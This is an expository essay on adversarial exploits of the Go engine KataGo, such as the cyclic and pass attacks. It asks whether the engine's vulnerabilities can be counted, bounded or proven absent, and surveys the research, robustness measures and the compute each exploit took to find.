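# Can the exploitable weaknesses of a Go engine be bounded, and when can one be called the last?

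## Go engines, exploits, and the question of the last one

A Go engine is a computer program that plays Go, a board game for two players. In March 2016 the engine AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Engines have grown stronger since, and even the best professionals no longer expect to win an ordinary game against the top ones. The strongest open-source engine is KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019.

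In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs that won nearly all their games against the Go engine KataGo but lost to human amateurs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). A *vulnerability* here means a weakness that an opponent far weaker at ordinary Go can use to win reliably. An *exploit* is a concrete strategy that uses a vulnerability, and a *repair* is any change meant to remove a vulnerability. Researchers have found new exploits after each repair of KataGo so far. This raises the question of whether an engine's weaknesses can be usefully bounded, and whether anyone could ever have good reason to call the latest exploit the last.

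### The rules that matter

Black and White take turns placing a stone of their own colour on an empty point of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a string, and the empty points next to a string are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing string captures it and takes the whole string off the board.

The aim of Go is to control more of the board than the opponent. Most computer Go research uses a short rule set by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, which Tromp's *The game of Go* (2014) lists as ten numbered rules. A player scores one point for each of her stones on the board and one for each empty intersection in an area that only her stones border. Either player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game.

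Much of the skill in Go lies in judging which groups of stones will survive. An empty point that a group encloses is an eye. An opposing stone placed there would normally have no liberties and be removed immediately. To capture a group with two separate eyes, the opponent would have to fill both at once, so the group is safe. A group without two eyes may still survive by capturing neighbouring opposing groups before they capture it. The *cyclic attack*, the exploit researchers have studied most, targets this judgement. The engine overestimates the safety of a group that forms a closed loop, and loses it.

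A game of Go could go on for ever, because in some positions each side can retake a single stone and restore the earlier board. Superko rules prevent this. Positional superko, the version Tromp and Taylor use, forbids any move that repeats an earlier arrangement of stones. Situational superko forbids the repetition only when the same player is to move as before. Tromp notes that the difference matters in exceedingly rare cases, but an exploit can rely on a rare case, and one described in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) depends on a recapture that positional superko forbids.

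Scoring needs similar care because human players agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them, whereas a program scores what is on the board. Wang and colleagues used a variant of the Tromp-Taylor rules that first removes stones an algorithm can prove are lost. They chose it because KataGo had trained on it at least as often as on any other set of rules. KataGo's *Supported Go Rules* lists many other options for scoring and repetition, and the engine takes the chosen options as part of its input. Anyone making a claim about its weaknesses therefore has to state which rules were in force.

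### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is built around a neural network that takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates how likely the player is to win from the position. Even without look-ahead, the policy head of the network that Wang and colleagues attacked played at about the level of a top-100 European player.

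The engine then improves on these first guesses by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round starts from the current board and walks down the tree. At the engine's own turns it follows the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average value estimate over the positions already examined after *c*, and P(c) is the policy head's probability for *c*. N is the number of positions in the tree from the present one downwards, n(c) is the number from *c* downwards, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search reverses the sign of the second term and follows the move that looks worst for the engine. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the engine adds it, evaluates it with the network and updates the averages. After the last round, the engine usually plays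 the move with the largest branch.

The first term is larger for moves that have done well so far. The second is larger for moves that the search has rarely examined, by an amount that depends on the policy head. With α = 1 and N = 101, an unexamined move gets a bonus of 5 if its policy probability is 50 per cent, but only 0.01 if its probability is 0.1 per cent, and the search may then leave it alone for a long time.

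The engine's number of *visits* is how many positions it examines before each move, and more visits make it play better. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits in their tests of a KataGo network from late 2023. Many experiments give the engine 4,096 visits.

Simple exploits can survive search, because search exposes a blunder in the network's first guess only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. When the value head errs in the same direction on a whole family of positions, the average of a thousand estimates is about as wrong as a single one, until some line in the tree reaches the capture itself. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in the cyclic games. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the loop was captured. More visits made the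 engine harder to beat, but the adversary still won most of its games at ten million visits a move.

The network learns by self-play, which Wu describes in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview. The network plays better with search than alone, so the engine uses search to play many games against itself. Training then adjusts the policy head to predict the moves the search favoured, and the value head to predict who won. The improved network makes the search better, and the cycle repeats. Training the network in Wang and colleagues' main experiments took more than 15,000 days of computation on a V100, a graphics processor for data centres.

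There was reason to expect that such training would leave little to exploit. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, and in a two-player game like Go an equilibrium strategy cannot be exploited. Wang and colleagues add that, in practice, self-play tends to find the easy exploits, and training then teaches the engine to resist them. But KataGo only approximates the ideal, and the positions in its training games come mostly from two equally strong copies of one player. Those games may seldom contain the odd shapes that a much weaker and more single-minded opponent would build.

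KataGo also keeps changing. Volunteers supply computing power to a public training run, whose website was still posting updates in September 2026. The name "KataGo" therefore covers a long series of networks, and any experiment tests one of them at a stated number of visits.

### How researchers train an adversary

The fixed engine under attack is the *victim*, and the program that researchers train to beat it is the *adversary*. The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. It is a neural network with tree search, built on KataGo's training methods.

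The main change is in the games the adversary learns from. Wang and colleagues replaced self-play with a method they call victim-play, in which the adversary plays against a frozen copy of the victim. They train the adversary only on positions where it is to move, because the goal is to beat the victim rather than imitate it.

A second change is to how the search predicts the opponent's moves. An ordinary engine's search uses the engine's own network for both sides, which is reasonable when the opponent is a copy. The adversary's search instead samples the victim's moves from the victim's policy head, so it can plan around mistakes that this particular opponent tends to make. The version of the method that uses less compute treats the victim as if it played without search, and so underestimates its strength. Another version uses more compute to simulate the victim's search as well.

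This requires gray-box access, which means the attacker can feed any position into the victim's network and read the output, but cannot see the network's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has at least this much access. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), a plain-language account by members of the same team, notes that an attacker could sample moves in this way from any publicly available Go program.

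An adversary that starts from random weights loses almost every game against a strong victim, and it learns little about how to win from those losses. The researchers therefore kept KataGo's extra training targets, such as predicting which player will end up owning each point, so that even lost games carried some information. They also used a curriculum in which the adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo, moved on to a later one each time its win rate passed a threshold, and then faced victims with more and more visits.

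A high win rate alone would not show that KataGo had a vulnerability, since an adversary trained for long enough might simply be a better Go player. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation the adversary used and looked for a circle of results, as in rock-paper-scissors. They found one, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and human amateurs beat the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and amateur player, then studied the adversary's games and used the cyclic attack to beat superhuman engines without a program's help.

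### The exchange of July 2023

Gleave and colleagues published their account on 14 July 2023, and it also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many readers follow AI research. One reader there, called the sceptic here, found the work impressive but unsurprising, since neural networks have no useful worst-case guarantees. The sceptic predicted that many people would wrongly conclude that the researchers had found the one thing KataGo had missed, and that a quick fix for circular groups would leave no more vulnerabilities.

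Another reader, the optimist, answered that this was the likely outcome. This reader thought the result was a curiosity at best, because the cause was probably already known (large loops on the board) and new training would almost certainly fix it.

The question about a last exploit comes from the sceptic's reply. The sceptic conceded that, after a repair, people might well never meet another vulnerability in current Go engines, because hardly anyone has a reason to look, and that even the cyclic one might have stayed hidden if Adam Gleave had not devoted his doctoral research to failures of this general kind. But the sceptic considered whether more vulnerabilities exist a separate question, and argued that although there can be only finitely many, this gives no assurance that the cyclic one is the last. To test the optimist's confidence, the sceptic asked whether the optimist would give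 odds of only 1:1000 that a search lasting 50 researcher-years would find a new vulnerability. The sceptic suspected not, and asked for testable predictions, preferably ones that would take less than 50 researcher-years to check.

The optimist did not take the bet, and narrowed the claim to the one vulnerability shown, which looked solvable. The remark had not been a prediction that the whole problem would go away.

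Later work counts against the broader hope and only partly supports the narrower one. Tseng and colleagues beat repaired versions of KataGo with new forms of the cyclic attack and with one exploit that involves no loop. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong, but he regards the underlying problem as unsolved.

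### Existence, discovery and effort

The optimist and the sceptic were arguing about three questions at once, and each of them can have its own answer.

*Does another vulnerability exist?* For a fixed network playing under fixed rules with a fixed number of visits, the answer does not depend on whether anyone looks. Wang and colleagues write that their victim had to have weak spots, since perfect play is out of reach in so complex a game. That is safe to say about errors in general, but it does not show that a much weaker player could use one of them to win repeatedly, as the definition of a vulnerability requires.

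*Would a stated effort find it?* The answer depends equally on the search method and the amount of *search effort*, meaning the work people put into looking for exploits, measured in researcher-years, GPU-days or training runs. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weaknesses that the adversaries found. Directed search found them, but it nearly missed the cyclic attack. One of the researchers recalled in the LessWrong discussion that the team had considered cancelling the run that produced it, but let it continue because some processors were idle. A few days later the win rate jumped.

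Whether anyone will make that effort depends on money, curiosity and careers. A Go engine that loses to a trick does little harm, so people have little reason to look for such tricks.

The chance that an engine has another vulnerability can be very different from the chance that anyone will find it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a repaired engine has another vulnerability with probability 0.95, that 50 researcher-years of work would find it with probability 0.6 if it exists, that less work would not find it, and that the chance of anyone doing the work is 0.05. The chance that a new exploit is ever found is then 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.05, or just under 3 per cent. Under these assumptions, it is correct to say both that KataGo almost certainly has another vulnerability and that we will probably never see one. Neither claim justifies offering the sceptic's odds, because the chance of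 a discovery rises to 57 per cent if somebody does the work.

The researcher who recalled the near-cancellation had encountered the same confusion before the project produced any results. About half of the people who gave an opinion thought the search was extremely unlikely to find such a vulnerability. Most of the others thought that vulnerabilities obviously existed and that demonstrating one was pointless. Both groups were usually very confident, but their views did not strictly contradict each other, since a search can fail to find a weakness that exists.

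The wager is useful because it stipulates the search effort, so its prediction doesn't depend on whether anyone has an incentive to look, and it could in principle be tested. Finding another vulnerability would prove that the cyclic one was not the last, but 50 years of fruitless searching would only make another less likely. How much less would depend on how likely the search was to find one if it existed.

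## What counts as one vulnerability, and whether the number can be bounded

The sceptic's wager needs a rule for what counts as a new vulnerability, and neither reader gave one. A researcher might move a cyclic attack to another corner of the board, put a different shape inside the loop, or beat a network already trained on loops. If each of these counts as new, researchers may never run out of exploits, but if none does, they have found very few since 2022.

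One vulnerability can mean a single position that the engine misjudges, a strategy that beats it, or a class of strategies that exploit the same kind of mistake. For each definition, there is an argument that the number of vulnerabilities is finite, but it barely constrains how large that number is.

### Misjudged positions

Each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white. That gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10^172, which MathWorld lists as an upper bound on the number of legal positions. Most of these arrangements are illegal because some string has no liberty. In January 2016 John Tromp computed the exact number of legal positions, about 2.1 × 10^170. If each misjudged board position counts as one error, an engine cannot have more errors than this.

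The number of possible games is also finite. Positional superko forbids repeating a position, so a game can contain at most about 2.1 × 10^170 placements of stones, and the two-pass rule limits the passes. But the number of games grows very quickly with board size. A 2 × 2 board has 57 legal positions and 386,356,909,593 possible games. On the full board, the number of positions alone is about 10^90 times the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the bound on games is too large to be useful.

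Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for errors close to ordinary play. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should have made no difference, inside territory that one player already held. The additions were allowed only if they barely changed either side's chance of winning, as estimated by an examiner, KataGo's network with 800 simulations (roughly, visits) per move. The attack succeeded if the engine under test chose a sound move in the original position but, in the altered one, chose a move that cut its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points in the examiner's estimate.

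Adding two stones was enough to make KataGo's network play a losing move in 92 per cent of the games when it played without search. When it used 50 simulations a move, the researchers succeeded in 13 of 19 games (68 per cent) that AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, had played against itself. Their abstract reports 58 per cent for losing moves, but their detailed results give that figure for a different test, in which the added stones distort the engine's estimate of who is winning.

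Three amateur players looked at 100 examples and quickly recognised 90 per cent of the additions as meaningless. When they were shown the right move for comparison, they also identified every losing move made by a network without search and 70 per cent of those made by an engine with search.

These results show that a search finds errors in most games, not that most positions contain one. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions, and the attack counted as successful if it found a single failure among them. At 50 simulations, the attack on the engine's moves queried the engine about 90,000 times per game on average. Success also depends on which games are used. When Lan and colleagues used games between a strong engine and a very weak one, the one-stone attack on the network's moves failed in all 20, perhaps because the winner was too obvious. There is therefore no single error rate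 that could be multiplied by the 2.1 × 10^170 legal positions to estimate the total number of errors.

Anyone counting misjudged positions would have to decide whether the same arrangement of stones with two different histories is one position or two, because KataGo's network also receives information about recent moves. In one of Lan and colleagues' examples, the network missed a killing move after the two meaningless stones, but found it when the input listed a different nearby move as the latest. The researchers could make the network harder to fool by averaging its output over two orderings of the recent moves.

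More importantly, a misjudged position is an exploit only if an opponent can bring it about in a real game, against an engine that is choosing its own moves. Lan and colleagues placed the extra stones themselves, and they write that they had no systematic way to guide an engine into such a position. An engine might therefore misjudge a vast number of positions that no weak player could reach on purpose, while a single exploit can produce a new misjudged position in every game.

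### Winning strategies

A strategy specifies a move for every situation a player might face. There are finitely many possible game histories, and each allows at most 362 options (361 points and a pass), so if H is the number of histories, there are at most 362^H deterministic strategies. There are infinitely many randomized strategies, since an adversary with two winning openings could mix them in any proportion. The number of strategies is therefore finite only if such mixtures are excluded.

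Counting strategies also produces many duplicates. Two strategies may differ only in what they do in a situation that never arises against the victim, so they win exactly the same games. Others may differ only in the order of two unrelated moves. A list of every winning strategy would be very long even if KataGo had only one weakness.

The word "reliably" in the definition of a vulnerability raises a more practical difficulty. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of training against successive adversaries, then trained two new adversaries against the resulting network. These won 81 and 91 per cent of their games when the network had 512 visits a move, but only 4 and 5 per cent when it had 4,096. The engine therefore plainly has these vulnerabilities at the lower setting, but arguably has neither at the higher one. A third adversary, the last from the nine rounds, still won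 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits. That is less than half, so it may not count as reliable, but a player with such a poor strategy would normally expect to win almost no games against a superhuman engine.

A single setting can matter as much as the number of visits. One of the two new adversaries spends its first few moves passing. When this adversary plays Black, KataGo could pass in reply and win at once on komi, the points White receives for moving second, but a setting called conservativePass prevents this. With the setting off, the attack as Black fails. Tseng and colleagues think training without the setting would have led to another cyclic attack. Anyone listing vulnerabilities would still need to say whether this exploit belongs to the network or to its configuration.

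Whether a weakness counts as a vulnerability can also depend on the scoring rule. Lan and colleagues did not accept an early adversary from Wang's team as a real win over KataGo, because it won only under a literal reading of the Tromp-Taylor rules that leaves dead stones on the board. They judged that it lost those games under any realistic scoring.

A claim about the last exploit therefore has to specify the network, visits, rules, engine settings and the win rate that counts as success. If it leaves any of these open, whether a later discovery refutes it can depend on how the claim is read.

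### Exploit classes

When people ask whether the cyclic attack was the last vulnerability, they usually mean the last class of vulnerability. They would not be surprised to see a larger loop or one elsewhere on the board. If the number of strategies is finite, so is the number of classes, because a finite collection cannot be sorted into more groups than it has members. But the number of classes depends almost entirely on the sorting rule. It is one if all ways to lose to a much weaker player count as the same class, and astronomical if exploits are separated by the exact place of every stone.

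The published accounts of one set of experiments show how much the count can vary. In an abstract presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, Tseng and colleagues reported "several qualitatively distinct adversarial strategies" that beat the defended engines. Their January 2025 version describes most of the reliably effective attacks as different realisations of one overall class, the cyclic attack. The later version adds some adversaries, but the main change is in how it groups them. It lists 15 adversaries that the team trained, 14 of which use some form of loop. The exception is the "gift" attack, which relies on superko and starts when the victim gives away two stones for no good reason. The same work can therefore be counted as 15 exploits or two classes, and a statistical estimate of what remains unseen will depend heavily on which count it uses.

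Both descriptions are defensible, because people and engines sort the attacks differently. Some loop attacks build a tiny group inside the loop, some build a very large one, and others depend on kos, the shapes in which players can retake a single stone. Tseng and colleagues say these differences do not change the difficulty for a human, who would almost certainly know how to beat all of the attacks after learning to beat one. Learning to resist one form gave KataGo only limited protection against the next.

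One might therefore group two exploits together if training against one also removes the other. An experiment can settle whether they meet this repair rule. In early 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and from one cyclic adversary to the training data. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary's at 512 visits from 91 per cent to zero. A newly trained cyclic adversary then won 75 per cent of its games against the repaired network at 4,096 visits. Under the repair rule its attack belongs to a new class, although any Go player would recognise it as the same cyclic attack.

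The repair rule also may not sort exploits into consistent classes. In a consistent sorting, if A belongs with B, then B belongs with A, and if A belongs with B and B with C, then A belongs with C. Repair might fail both requirements. Training against a difficult exploit might remove an easy one, but not the reverse. Training against A might remove B, and training against B might remove C, while training against A leaves C intact. The outcome also depends on how long the training lasts and what else is in the data. The rule based on the kind of mistake is better for deciding whether an exploit is the last, and it agrees with the 2025 grouping. However, it relies on human judgement and may have to change if two apparent kinds of mistake turn out to share a cause.

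No useful bound on the number of classes is known under that rule. A bound would need a theorem connecting how a network learns to the kinds of mistake it can make. The KataGo network of December 2023 has about 26 million parameters, so it cannot store a separate answer for each of 10^170 positions and has to generalise. That makes errors likely, but the network's size does not determine how many kinds of error there are.

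### Three definitions of robustness

If the weaknesses cannot be counted, one can ask how hard they are to exploit. Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways, and an engine can do well by one definition and badly by another.

The first is *human robustness*. Suppose an all-knowing observer can choose moments to hand the engine's decision to a person of ordinary skill. The engine is human-robust if there are no moments at which that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. "Intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as some beginners' rush to capture stones that cannot escape anyway, which wastes moves but could happen to stop a cyclic attack. The definition is also limited to a specified set of opponents, since one can always invent an opponent that resigns whenever it detects a human.

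None of the defended engines met this standard. An amateur can avoid their blunders almost every time, for example by capturing the weak group inside the loop before the adversary captures the loop itself. Human robustness comes closest to capturing what people find disturbing about these exploits, and it does not depend on how many there are. But testing it requires an attack, because someone has to find the moments when a human should step in.

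The second definition, *training-compute robustness*, puts a price on the attack. Tseng and colleagues state it in words, which translate into

R_p(π) = min { C(T) : T ∈ 𝒯, I(π_T) ≤ I(π), Pr(π_T beats π) ≥ 1 − p }

Here π is the engine's way of choosing moves, and I(π) is the computation it spends on each move. T is a method of training an adversary, drawn from a set 𝒯 of possible methods. It produces the adversary π_T and uses computation C(T). R_p(π) is the least computation needed to train an adversary that can win at least a fraction 1 − p of its games without spending more computation per move than the engine does.

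One of the fresh adversaries mentioned above took 1,401 GPU-days to train on V100 processors. It won 81 per cent of its games against the network from the nine rounds, which searched 512 visits a move, so p is 0.19. The adversary searched 600 visits a move, but only about half of these used the victim's large network and the rest used a much smaller one, so it appears to satisfy the condition on computation per move. R_0.19 is therefore at most 1,401 GPU-days. This is about 5 per cent of the 28,296 GPU-days used to train the victim, including the adversaries it had learned from.

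It is "at most" because the definition takes a minimum over every training method in the set, and an experiment tries only one. Another method might have achieved the same result with 100 GPU-days. Experiments can only lower the known upper bound, by finding an attack that succeeds with less compute. For p = 0.5, we know without an experiment that the minimum is no more than the compute needed to train the engine, because a copy of an engine wins half its games against the original. With full access to the weights, making that copy requires no training. Someone who calls an exploit the last needs a lower bound, an amount of compute below which no training method succeeds, and these experiments cannot provide one.

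The third definition, *inference-compute robustness*, measures how quickly the engine's win rate against an adversary rises with more visits. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues matched each engine against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. The defended engines needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies, which is a poor result. They did fairly well on this measure against the gift adversary and the one in the worked example, though both still expose mistakes that an amateur would avoid. More search can therefore reduce the damage an exploit does without correcting the misjudgement behind it.

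### Exploitability and ordinary imperfection

Game theory offers a single number that would settle the matter if it were zero. The *exploitability* of a player is its worst-case loss relative to an equilibrium, that is, to perfect play by both sides. Suppose that two players alternate colours and that komi rules out ties. Perfect players would then each win half the games, and the exploitability of an engine π is

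E(π) = 1/2 − min over σ of u(π, σ)

where σ ranges over all possible opponents and u(π, σ) is the share of games that π wins against σ. The value lies between 0 and 0.5. At 0 no opponent can win more than half the games, so there is nothing left to exploit.

An adversary gives only a lower bound on a network's exploitability, because the minimum is taken over all opponents and the adversary is just one of them. In Tseng and colleagues' list, the original cyclic adversary wins 97 per cent of games against a KataGo network of June 2022 at 4,096 visits. If colours alternate, the network's exploitability is at least 0.47. The best adversary they trained against the network of May 2024 wins 75 per cent at the same number of visits, which gives at least 0.25. The team stopped training this second adversary before its win rate had levelled off, and a better one would raise the bound, so the lower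 figure doesn't show that two years of repairs nearly halved KataGo's exploitability.

Zero exploitability is also a much stricter standard than having no vulnerabilities, because a perfect opponent would punish every mistake that turns a won game into a lost one. An engine that made one such mistake in most games would have an exploitability close to 0.5, even if no human and no program trained with little compute could ever take advantage of it. Exploitability therefore doesn't show whether beating an engine takes perfect play or only a simple trick.

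A match in July 2026 helps separate the two. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. He had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Shin chose it because he believed humans cannot beat AI in an even game, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He resigned the first game when he was 28.8 points behind by the computer's estimate. He won the second game, described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

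If the handicap was worth 18 points, KataGo gained about 47 points on Shin in the first game, 14 in the second and 7 in the third. These figures are rough because players take different risks when they are ahead, but they suggest that KataGo outplayed him in all three games and gained too little to overcome the handicap in the last two. KataGo was not playing perfectly either. Shin thought that one of its opening moves in the first game might have been a mistake worth about a point, although the move also surprised him and ruined a month of his preparation.

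None of these results is a vulnerability as defined here. Shin is not far weaker than other strong players at ordinary Go, and he would not claim that he could win consistently even with the head start he needed. He prepared for months and won by playing excellent Go, whereas an amateur using a cyclic attack wins on even terms with moves that would be bad against almost anyone else. KataGo may always lose a point here and there, but that has little bearing on whether another exploit class exists.

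### What a proof would require

The surest way to rule out exploits is to solve the game. A *weak solution* gives the result of perfect play from the starting position and a strategy that secures it against every possible reply. The strategy needs only one good move at each of its own turns. If each turn offered 200 choices and a game lasted 200 turns, there would be 200^200 lines of play, or about 10^460. A proof would have to follow one choice on each of the solver's 100 turns and all 200 on each of the opponent's, which leaves 200^100 lines, or about 10^230. Checking a fixed engine would take the same kind of search, using the move the engine actually plays at each of its turns.

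Researchers have done this for checkers. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, after a computation that began in 1989. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. A Go board with 43 points, one more than a 6 × 7 board, has roughly as many by a crude count that lets each point be empty, black or white.

Erik van der Werf's program solved Go on the 5 × 5 board in 2002, and by 2009 he and Mark Winands had solved rectangular boards of up to 30 points. The full board has 361. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's developer regards 8 × 8 Go as "tentatively (non-rigorously) solved" because KataGo can list most of the best opening lines, even though many less important ones remain uncertain. That may be enough for a player who wants to know the best opening, but it doesn't rule out exploits, since an opponent looking for one has every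 reason to enter the lines that good players consider unimportant.

Small boards seem to be safer in practice. In Tseng and colleagues' tests, the characteristic cyclic and gift attacks won only on boards of 11 × 11 or larger. The adversaries also won on 7 × 7 and 8 × 8 boards, but those games looked like ordinary Go with a komi that favoured Black. This fits the idea that an engine can come close to perfect play on a small enough board, but it gives little reason to think engines are safe on 19 × 19.

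Search offers another kind of guarantee. Lan and colleagues point out that an engine with unlimited simulations would always find the best move, because it would enumerate every outcome. KataGo's search gives neglected moves a growing bonus, so it keeps returning to every move with a nonzero probability. The tree eventually reaches the ends of the games, where the rules determine the result and the network's evaluation no longer matters.

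However, this can take more visits than is practical. Suppose that the policy head gives the saving move a probability of 0.1 per cent, and that the value head rates it 50 percentage points less likely to win than the engine's favourite move. With the constant α set to 1, the search first tries the saving move after about 250,000 visits. If the move works only when the engine follows it with another that looks just as bad, the search must visit the first move about 250,000 times before it tries the second. By the same formula, that takes about 1.6 × 10^16 visits in total. At ten million visits a move, already far more than in ordinary play, the engine would fall short by a factor of more than a billion. Real engines adjust the formula in various ways, but correct play in the limit does not guarantee correct play within any number of visits that a computer can perform.

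A certified defence would be a compromise, since its proof would cover only a limited set of attacks. For image classifiers, researchers can sometimes prove that no change to a picture below a fixed size will alter the answer. Tseng and colleagues note that Go has no such obvious measure of a small change. An adversary chooses half the moves in the game, so it is not confined to small changes to a position that the engine has already judged correctly.

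Lan and colleagues' experiment suggests what a local guarantee could look like. Where their search went through the permitted additions to a recorded game and found no failure, they had something close to a proof that no such addition would mislead the engine there. But the search covered only about 600,000 positions from one game, and it relied on a stronger version of KataGo to identify mistakes. Because that version could also make low-level mistakes, the researchers gave it the best move from the original position as a hint. The guarantee could still miss mistakes that the stronger version failed to recognise.

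Training methods that aim directly at an equilibrium can handle games as large as Go. Tseng and colleagues mention one for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's. Such methods may well leave fewer weaknesses than ordinary self-play. But they only approximate an equilibrium, and measuring how close the approximation is requires finding the best possible opponent, which is the original problem. Tseng and colleagues had no certificate for the three defences they tried on Go, and tested each one by training new adversaries against it.

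## The exploits found in KataGo since 2022 and what each cost to find

Without a proof, people have learned about KataGo's exploits by searching for them. Two overlapping teams, Wang et al. and later Tseng et al., found all the exploits described below. They used much the same search method each time, and they report the compute it took in V100 GPU-days, converting from the other processors they used.

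### The pass attack and its repair

The first exploit worked only when KataGo's network played with little or no search. Wang and colleagues found it by training an adversary for 20.4 GPU-days, about a thousandth of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the network without search. It secures one corner of the board and scatters stones over the rest, where KataGo surrounds them. KataGo then passes as if it had won, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game.

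Most of KataGo's territory doesn't count because the adversary's stray stones border its empty areas, while the adversary's corner counts in full. The rules would have removed stones that were provably lost, but KataGo stopped playing before that could be proved. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its predicted margin of victory averaged about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

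Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, so the engine lost to the pass attack under the rules it had trained on and was set to use. The exploit was therefore not a misunderstanding about scoring, even though a human opponent would have agreed that the stray stones were dead. A better reason to discount the attack is that a little search defeats it. At 8 visits the adversary won 15 per cent of its games, or 88 per cent if it used extra computation to simulate KataGo's search. At 16 visits it won only 8 per cent even with the simulation. The researchers estimate that this network needs about 128 visits to play at a superhuman level.

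Some networks were so weak without search that they could be beaten without training an adversary. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random legal moves, but passes if KataGo has just passed and would lose if the game ended there. It won every game against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through the engine's training. With four visits, that network too became much harder to beat.

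The researchers fixed the weakness by changing KataGo's code so that it can pass only when it has no legal moves or when all its legal moves lie inside territory it provably controls. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the repaired engine.

But the repair introduced a new weakness. In a *seki*, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their stones, so neither player should move there. An engine that isn't allowed to pass will eventually have to. In one example, the unrepaired KataGo with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the repaired version plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. Wang and colleagues discovered the weakness when they trained an adversary from the weights of an early KataGo network. The adversary consistently beat the repaired engine by setting up such positions, but lost to the unrepaired one. They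 do not report how much compute the training took.

### An earlier exploit of AlphaZero

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues had already found something very like the pass attack in a different engine. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), they attacked their own copy of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by self-play. Once AlphaZero's way of choosing moves is fixed, finding the best reply to it is a single-player problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning can tackle. Their attacker also searched ahead, using AlphaZero's own network to predict AlphaZero's moves.

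In Go, the attacker learned an effective exploit regardless of how many simulations AlphaZero ran per move, although more simulations made the exploit take longer to find. In one example, the attacker keeps playing until the board is almost full, and then both players pass. AlphaZero, which had predicted a certain win until the end, loses because the score is counted without removing dead stones. Human players would have removed them and given AlphaZero the win.

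Timbers and colleagues traced how search failed to prevent this. AlphaZero's network gave passing a very low probability, so passing entered the search tree only near the end of the game, when the network rated it a certain win. In one case, further search lowered that estimate to 0.23, but AlphaZero still passed because the early estimates had already drawn so many simulations to that move. Their best guess is that such boards came up only at the very start of AlphaZero's training, and that it had since forgotten that passing on them loses.

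This exploit should not be counted among KataGo's, since the victim was a different engine. Even in a count across engines, it probably belongs in the same class as the pass attack, because both victims pass when the literal score is against them. The main difference is how much search the exploit still works against. Wang and colleagues cite a later version of the AlphaZero work, with win rates of 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 simulations plays at a level between that of the world's 300th-best player and slightly above that of the best.

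The same project also tried to exploit AlphaZero agents in chess. The attacker succeeded against an agent from early in training but not against one trained at least twice as long. Yet the fully trained agent's network, playing without search, could not beat the lowest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. Timbers and colleagues think their attacker failed because it never won at the start and so had nothing to learn from. If they are right, we can conclude little from the failure about how sound the chess agent was.

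### The first cyclic attack

After repairing the passing weakness, Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack by training a new adversary from random weights. The adversary trained through 28 stages of increasingly strong opponents, ending with the repaired KataGo at 131,072 visits.

The adversary first places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, which has few liberties and cannot escape. But because it overestimates how safe the ring is, it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The ring is often so large that its capture decides the game.

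The adversary won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games against the repaired engine at 4,096 visits, and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unrepaired one, so the ban on early passing had not caused this weakness. It won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million. With so few games, the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from the high 50s to the low 80s. More search is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

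The whole run took 2,223 GPU-days, but the adversary had found the exploit well before the end. It won 65 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days, and 94 per cent after 1,206. The remaining thousand or so GPU-days raised its win rate by less than two percentage points.

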